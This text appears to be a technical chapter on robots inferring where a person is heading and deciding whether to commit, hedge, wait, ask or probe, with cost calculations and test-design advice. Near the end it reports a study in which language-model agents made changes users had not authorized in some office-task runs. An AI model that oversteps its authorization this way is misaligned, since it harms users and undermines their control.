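A robot can also choose where to stand so that the person's next action reveals their goal. On the open floor, it could stand directly in front of the person at the start. This serves the same purpose as the barrier in the airport hall, except that the robot arrives after the person does. The walk to either bench still takes five steps, but the first step now shows which bench the person is heading for.

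Gall and colleagues let an observer plan a sequence of such changes while the other agent is moving, including changes that help only later. The observer can then respond to what it has already seen, whereas a layout redesigned in advance has to suit everyone who might come through. But the other agent has no chance to learn the new layout before moving through it.

As with the crate that blocked a passage, the robot has to allow for its own position when it interprets the person's next step. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) raises the same problem for cars that explain maneuvers and prepare the driver to take control. Such a car helps shape the behavior it observes, so methods for inferring the driver's state may work differently depending on how the car obtained its observations.

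### Asking

A short question could settle the person's goal before they take a step, whereas watching from that moment means waiting four steps. If the question stops both the robot and the person for one step, it adds two steps in total, fewer than watching. At the junction, waiting one more step adds 1.7 steps on average, including detours caused by wrong turns, which is slightly fewer than the question adds. A question that the person can answer by pointing as they walk would add only the robot's one step. Asking must still save more steps than it adds, compared with simply using the far spot.

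Questions are useful when informative actions come late or are hard to see, but less so when the person can't easily answer, for instance because they are wearing ear protection or talking to someone else. Ghose and colleagues add that an answer can leave many details open. If someone asks for oatmeal without saying whether to use milk or water, the robot would have to ask several more questions or watch what the person does. The researchers suggest combining the two, using language to narrow the list of goals and actions to fill in the details.

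When there are many possible goals, the robot should choose a question that divides them well. Gall and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Mirsky and others that asks whether a rough version of a plan could develop into the right one, so one answer can rule out a large share of the hypotheses. With 16 equally likely goals, four yes-or-no questions are enough if each halves the remaining goals. But four questions in a row would annoy most people, and the robot may need only the first.

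Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World*, address a related choice for language-model agents that handle requests such as changing a flight. The missing information may be a preference that only the customer knows, or a fact that the agent could look up. Their system samples several interpretations of what the customer wants and works out the probability of each next action under each interpretation. It then splits the uncertainty about the next action, measured as entropy, into two parts:

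total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within each one

If the disagreement is above a threshold, the agent asks the customer. If the disagreement is low but the second part is high, the agent checks the facts. Otherwise it acts. The robot with the crate could use the same rule. If it would use one passage for someone going to A and the other for someone going to B, the interpretations disagree and it should ask. If it doesn't know whether the far spot is full, it should go and look, because asking the person about their goal won't help. If the person could be going to either bench A or the tool rack beyond it, the robot doesn't need to ask, because it would do the same thing in both cases.

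With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the disagreement in the crate example is 0.61 (using natural logarithms), well above the threshold of 0.25 that Li and colleagues used. After one step toward A it falls to 0.21 and the robot stops asking, but after one step toward B it is still 0.55. This measure depends only on how much the actions differ, not on how much harm a wrong one would do, so a robot handling chemicals would need a much lower threshold.

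On a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customers, the system completed 28.2 percent of tasks on average, compared with 23.6 percent for the best earlier method and 17.4 percent for an agent without the asking or fact-checking step. A version with only the asking step completed 25.2 percent, and one with only the fact-checking step completed 22.9 percent. These rates are low partly because the agent was a small model. With a stronger model, the full system completed 48.2 percent, compared with 37.1 percent for that model alone.

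In the benchmark records that Li and colleagues analyzed, 89.1 percent of cases of missing information concerned facts about the world, and only 10.9 percent concerned the customer. The proportions would be different in a workshop, but an agent can easily trouble people with questions it could answer for itself. The system asks first and checks second, because the right fact to check may depend on what the customer wants. For a considerate agent, checking first often makes more sense, because its checks don't disturb anyone, while a question interrupts a walker who, unlike a customer, hasn't started a conversation with the robot.

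### Learning from when people step in

A robot can also act on a guess and let people correct it. The correction shows where they want the robot to go, and its timing may help identify their goal. If a robot arm moves toward the wrong hole, someone will probably stop it once the mistake is clear, so a correction at that moment is more likely under some goals than others.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this on records of 120 people supervising a robot arm that placed shapes in holes. The task was like the one in the earlier study of legible motion, and the records contained 3,585 corrections. One model inferred the goal from where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first pushed, another from when they stepped in, and a third from both.

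Using both gave the most accurate early estimate of the goal when the data excluded corrections made in the last tenth of the movement. When those corrections were included, the model that ignored timing did better, because people who step in that late usually take hold of the arm close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because by then the arm was almost exactly where they wanted it.

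A robot that works under supervision could use this finding to start cooperating with a correction before the person finishes it. But the researchers analyzed the data afterwards and haven't yet used the model to control a robot. The participants also had a reason to watch closely, because the researchers had promised them a bonus for successful trials. The person in the corridor has no such reason. If they say nothing while the robot carries its crate toward the passage to B, they may be going to A or may not have noticed.

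### When probing is an imposition

Every probe affects the person being probed. A question interrupts them, a robot in their path may slow them down, and any successful probe reveals something they might have preferred to keep private. Steering adds another problem because the robot chooses its actions to make the person reveal information, and the person may never know it is doing so.

Ghose and colleagues also used this idea for a robot that hunts a human-controlled robot in hide-and-seek. The seeker shows itself so that the hider flees toward a critical decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. In trials on real robots, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, while two simpler strategies took 24 and 39 steps longer. This is fair in a game, but the kitchen robot uses much the same planner, and the study's discussion of limitations doesn't address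 consent, though it covers mistakes, changing goals and faulty sensors.

One reply is that a robot in a shared space influences people whatever it does. A robot that never probes will sometimes block a passage, and a 6-step detour is also an imposition. This is a good argument against treating probes as uniquely suspect. But getting in someone's way to find out where they are going is still different from doing so by accident, and most people would mind it more if they knew.

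Probes that are useful in themselves have a better defense. The robot that fetches the gloves saves the person a trip whichever bench they want, and they lose only some privacy. The robot that stands in front of the person is harder to defend because, although it adds no steps to either bench, it can lengthen the walk to a place that isn't on the list of goals, as the airport barrier can.

A builder can account for part of the objection in the considerate reward by counting the person's delay at the same rate as any other delay the robot causes. The planner in the kitchen doesn't do this, because its objective has no separate term for the person's time. Privacy and consent are harder to express as a number of steps, so it seems better to treat them as conditions that a probe must meet before the robot compares it with other actions.

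The first condition is that the answer could change what the robot does. If it is going to use the far spot anyway, it should not try to find out where the person is going. It should also try ways of finding out that don't involve the person, such as checking the map or moving somewhere with a better view that isn't in their way. It should learn no more than it needs, so if it asks where to place the crate, "Left or right?" is enough.

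A physical probe should leave every goal that still fits as easy to reach as before, with some room for goals that aren't on the list. It should also still work if the robot explains it to the person. Fetching the gloves would, since the person still needs the drill or the saw after hearing the robot's reason. The seeker's trick fails because a hider who knew about it would run somewhere else.

Asking interrupts people, but it partly makes up for this by letting them refuse to answer. They are free to refuse only if doing so leaves them no worse off. So a robot that gets no answer should take the crate to the far spot, if there is room, and shouldn't then steer the person into revealing what they just declined to tell it.

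## Choosing a response and testing it

A builder has to measure committing, hedging, waiting and asking in the same unit to choose between them. Steps work well for the crate if one of the person's steps counts as much as one of the robot's. Waiting needs its own weight, because a robot holding the crate may be able to do other work in the meantime. Let d be the penalty, in steps, for delaying the crate by one step. The earlier comparisons set d to 1, but it could be as low as 0.3 if nobody needs the crate soon.

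Suppose the person is just setting off and always takes the shortest route. The table gives the cost of each response for the usual 6-step detour and for a 20-step one, where q is the cost of asking a question that immediately reveals the person's goal.

| Response | 6-step detour, average | 6-step detour, worst case | 20-step detour, average | 20-step detour, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A and block the passage to B | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 20 |
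| Hedge with the far spot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for the fourth step | 4d | 4d | 4d | 4d |
| Ask, then act | q | q | q | q |

With the 6-step detour, committing is slightly better than hedging on average. Hedging becomes better once 0.3 times the detour exceeds 2, at about 6.7 steps. Waiting is better than committing when 4d is less than 1.8, so when d is below 0.45.

A worst-case rule changes the choice from committing to hedging, because committing could add 6 steps and hedging adds at most 2. With the 20-step detour, both rules favor the far spot. The rules disagree only for detours between 2 and 6.7 steps, so a builder whose detours are all much longer than that doesn't have to choose between the rules.

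### What it is worth to find out

*Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* (2023) describes the value of information as the expected gain in value, or reduction in cost, from obtaining it. If the robot knew which bench the person wanted, it could use the other passage at no cost, so an immediate answer is worth the cost of the best response without it. That cost is 1.8 steps when d is above 0.45, and 1.2 steps at d = 0.3, where the best response is to wait.

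A safe option that adds few steps removes most of the reason to question people. Raising the detour to 20 steps makes a mistake more than three times as bad, but the most an answer can be worth rises only from 1.8 to 2 steps, because the robot can always use the far spot. For the same reason, the break-even point for waiting rises only from 0.45 to 0.5. If the far spot is full, however, an answer is worth up to 6 steps, and waiting beats committing at any d below 1.5.

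A question that stops both the person and the robot for one step has a loss of 1 + d. With the 6-step detour, the robot should wait if d is below one third, ask if d is between one third and 0.8, and commit if d is above 0.8. If the person can answer by pointing as they walk, the loss from asking is d, which is always less than the loss from waiting four steps. These figures leave out privacy and annoyance, which the conditions for a fair probe have to cover.

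Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into REVOIR, an assistant that handles ambiguous requests in ordinary language. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. For each question it could ask, the assistant simulates the user's answer, updates the weights, and estimates how good its best action would then be.
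3. It subtracts the cost of asking and answering.
4. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

Many other systems ask questions until their uncertainty falls below a threshold, regardless of how much a mistake would matter. Such a system would ask the person about a crate even if they could step over it.

In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, an uncertainty threshold and a version based on information gain came close to REVOIR's accuracy, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and its accuracy didn't improve consistently, so a builder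 can't assume that a reasoning model will ask when it should.

REVOIR also allows for corrections after it acts. In tests with a small model, it asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall when users could correct its answers, while the other methods needed more. The same reasoning applies to the crate if the person can call out and have the robot move it. A robot that asks must do so on every walk, while one that relies on corrections needs them on only three walks in ten. At d = 0.3, a question that stops both the robot and the person counts as 1.3 lost steps, so asking is better only if a correction counts as more than 4.3. This assumes that the person notices the crate in time.

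REVOIR looks only one question ahead. A language model played the users in these tests, so the results may not carry over to real people.

### When the person may wander

The penalty of 4d for waiting assumes that the fourth step makes the goal clear. If people behave noisily (β = 1), acting right after that step still leaves the average detour of 0.7 steps found earlier, so waiting is better than committing only when d is below about 0.27.

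The robot can do better by deciding again after each step. Suppose the fourth step is toward B. The probability of bench A is still 24 percent, so putting the crate in the passage to A has an expected loss of 0.24 × 6 = 1.44 steps. If the robot waits one more step at d = 0.3 and the person continues toward B, the probability of A falls to about 4 percent. The expected loss is then about 0.55, with 0.3 from the delay and 0.25 from the remaining risk.

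The same model predicts that the person will turn back about 30 percent of the time. The probabilities then return to 0.7 and 0.3, and committing risks 1.8 steps, on top of the 0.3 already lost by waiting. The average loss over both outcomes is about 1.0 steps, so waiting one more step is still better than risking 1.44, and this holds for any d below about 0.7. After a first step toward A, the remaining risk is only 0.33 steps and the robot should act.

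These later choices affect the first one. At d = 0.3, a plan that always acts after the fourth step loses 1.9 steps, which is worse than committing at the start. A plan that waits once more after a step toward B loses 1.77, which is slightly better than committing at the start. This small advantage doesn't matter in practice, and a slightly lower β would reverse it. But where the stakes are higher, a builder who leaves out the option to keep waiting could reject waiting by mistake.

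### A checklist

A robot will often lack some of these numbers. The following order starts with the checks that can make the others unnecessary.

1. Can the robot undo the action before it affects the person? If so, it can act on the most likely goal and keep watching. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that a degree of uncertainty may be acceptable for a reversible action but not for an irreversible one.
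2. Is there a cheap safe option? If its extra cost is negligible, the robot should take it. Otherwise, that cost is the most that waiting or asking could save.
3. How soon will the goal show? WCD gives the longest wait, and the expected-case measure gives a typical one. The robot should wait if the delay costs less than the best option so far, and check again after every step.
4. What does asking cost? The robot should count the person's time as well as its own, and ask only if the answer could change what it does.
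5. Could the true goal be missing from the list? Warning signs are that no listed goal explains the person's actions well, or that many strangers use the space.

The fifth check can overturn a decision to commit, so the robot should make it before any action it can't take back. Suppose one walk in 500 is to a first-aid kit in the passage to B, and blocking that walk is as bad as 100 extra steps. On average, this makes committing worse by the equivalent of 0.2 steps, so committing is no better than the far spot. A builder rarely knows such a probability, but can often tell which passage leads to something urgent.

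### What published tests measure

Tests of goal recognition measure whether the program names the right goal, but they score ambiguity differently. Suppose a recognizer ranks both benches equally at the junction. Pereira and colleagues count this as correct, because the true goal is among the most likely, and report separately how many goals the recognizer named. *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023) counts it as wrong, because the true goal must rank above every other goal. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) gives it one half, the chance of picking the true goal at random from those named.

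The same recognizer can therefore score 100, 0 or 50 percent. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* also reports scores for different fractions of the observed actions, which shows how quickly ambiguity decreases. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) also reports how long the program takes to run. None of these measures depends on how the robot responds, so they would stay the same even if it put its crate in the wrong passage.

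Tests of assistance come closer to measuring harm. In the cooking study, Ghose and colleagues counted the extra steps that the person and the robot took together, which doesn't show how many each of them took. Over 1,000 walks in the crate example, always committing to A adds about 1,800 steps and always using the far spot adds 2,000, so committing to A looks better by a combined count. But the 300 people going to B take all of the 1,800 steps, while the robot takes all of the 2,000. Ghose and colleagues did note that in the two trials with a real robot, the person had to do most of the work under the three weaker methods.

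Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured the person's cost separately from the length of the whole plan, and the two did not always match. In the gem game, compared with their full system, a version that ignored spoken instructions made plans 68 percent longer but raised the person's cost by only 46 percent. These figures show which assistant was better, but not whether the person would have been better off with no assistant.

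Tests of side effects measure more than task performance, but many of them measure changes to objects or to the agent's own abilities. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) measures how far the environment ends up from a baseline state and explicitly leaves out responsibility in interactions with other agents. Turner and colleagues later used the puzzles it introduced. Their score for delayed objectives counts only the agent's own returns, before and after it learns the objective. A builder could score the person the same way, by adding the steps they walked before their goal became clear to the fewest steps they still need.

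*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* does measure an effect on a bystander, by comparing the bystander's empowerment under a trained assistant and under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. By this measure, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The measure can detect losses that a test of reachability would miss. For example, if only the robot can open the door to bench B, the person may still reach the bench, but only when the robot lets them.

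The measure doesn't account for goals, so it doesn't show whether a blocked bench was the one the person wanted. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid that problem by reporting each agent's reward separately, but the other agents in their tests follow fixed policies and don't adapt to the considerate agent.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives evidence that measuring success alone hides harm. It tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks and checked whether they changed anything the user hadn't authorized. The models did so in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the requested goal. The rate was highest when the request was ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4 percent in tasks that were difficult for other reasons. Runs with an unauthorized change count equally whether the change is trivial or disastrous, and an authorized action that harms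 a colleague may not count.

### Building a test

A test of a considerate agent should vary how ambiguous the situation is and measure what happens to each party. For the robot with the crate, a builder could proceed as follows:

1. Generate many layouts in which the routes to different goals share between zero and eight opening steps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests a new random layout for every episode, so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing one.
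2. Make the robot act after zero, one, two or more observed steps. The steps should be an unbroken opening, not a random sample of the walk.
3. Use several kinds of simulated walkers: some who take the shortest way, some who wander, some who change their minds, and some whose goal isn't on the robot's list.
4. Run each walk three times, once with the robot, once with a robot that does nothing, and once with a robot that knows the goal.

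The difference between the first two runs measures the harm or benefit to the person, given their true goal. *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* mentions a related measure, value of helpfulness, which is how much an agent's actions can reduce the cost of a person's plan. A considerate agent's test must also allow negative values, for actions that increase the cost. Comparing the first run with the third shows how much of the cost comes from not knowing the goal. Real people can't repeat a walk as if for the first time, so a study with them would randomly assign each person to one version.

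The builder should record the person's and the robot's extra steps separately, along with every question and every step of waiting. The builder should also report the average harm for each goal and, separately, the harm in the worst few percent of walks. The SafeLife paper warns that an agent can easily learn to avoid the exact side effects its reward penalizes. Some kinds of harm and some kinds of walker should therefore appear only in the final test.

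Ghose and colleagues' two measures of timing are also useful. The first correct guess is the first step at which the robot guesses the true goal, and the last incorrect guess is the last step at which it guesses a wrong one. Ghose and colleagues warn that an early correct guess may be luck. The builder of a considerate agent should also record when the robot first took an action it couldn't undo, because a wrong guess before then may have harmed nobody.

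Testing for a rare harm takes many trials. In Javdani and colleagues' gift-wrapping study, the expected-cost robot had no collisions in 26 trials. If the trials were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true collision rate of almost 11 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, a builder would need about 300 trials without a collision.

### What each failure looks like

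| Pattern in the results | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Harm is high when the robot acts early and falls as it sees more steps | It commits too soon |
| Harm is near zero, but the robot's extra steps stay high after the goal is clear | It keeps hedging for no reason |
| Harm is near zero, but the robot finishes late or never | It waits too long or protects too many goals |
| Average harm is low, but people with the less common goal bear nearly all of it | It relies too heavily on the prior |
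| Harm jumps when walkers wander | It rules goals out too quickly |
| The first correct guess is early and the last incorrect guess is late | The early guess was luck, or the estimate is unstable |
| The last incorrect guess is early, but harm is still high | The recognizer works, and the choice of action is at fault |
| The robot often asks when every answer would lead to the same action | It asks to reduce uncertainty, whatever the answer is worth |
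| The robot is confident and harmful when the goal isn't on its list | It doesn't check whether any listed goal fits |

Several faults can produce the same pattern. If harm jumps when walkers wander, for instance, β may be too high or the cutoff for ignoring a goal may be too strict. The builder can tell which by rerunning the test with correct probabilities from the simulator in place of the robot's estimates. If the harm remains, the fault is in how the robot uses the probabilities.

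Simulated walkers can't show how people change their habits around a robot. Someone who has met a crate in the corridor three times may start going through the yard instead, which takes 10 extra steps. A test that begins at the corridor would miss this harm because that person no longer goes there. Researchers running a trial in a real workshop should therefore also count the people who stop using the corridor and ask them why.
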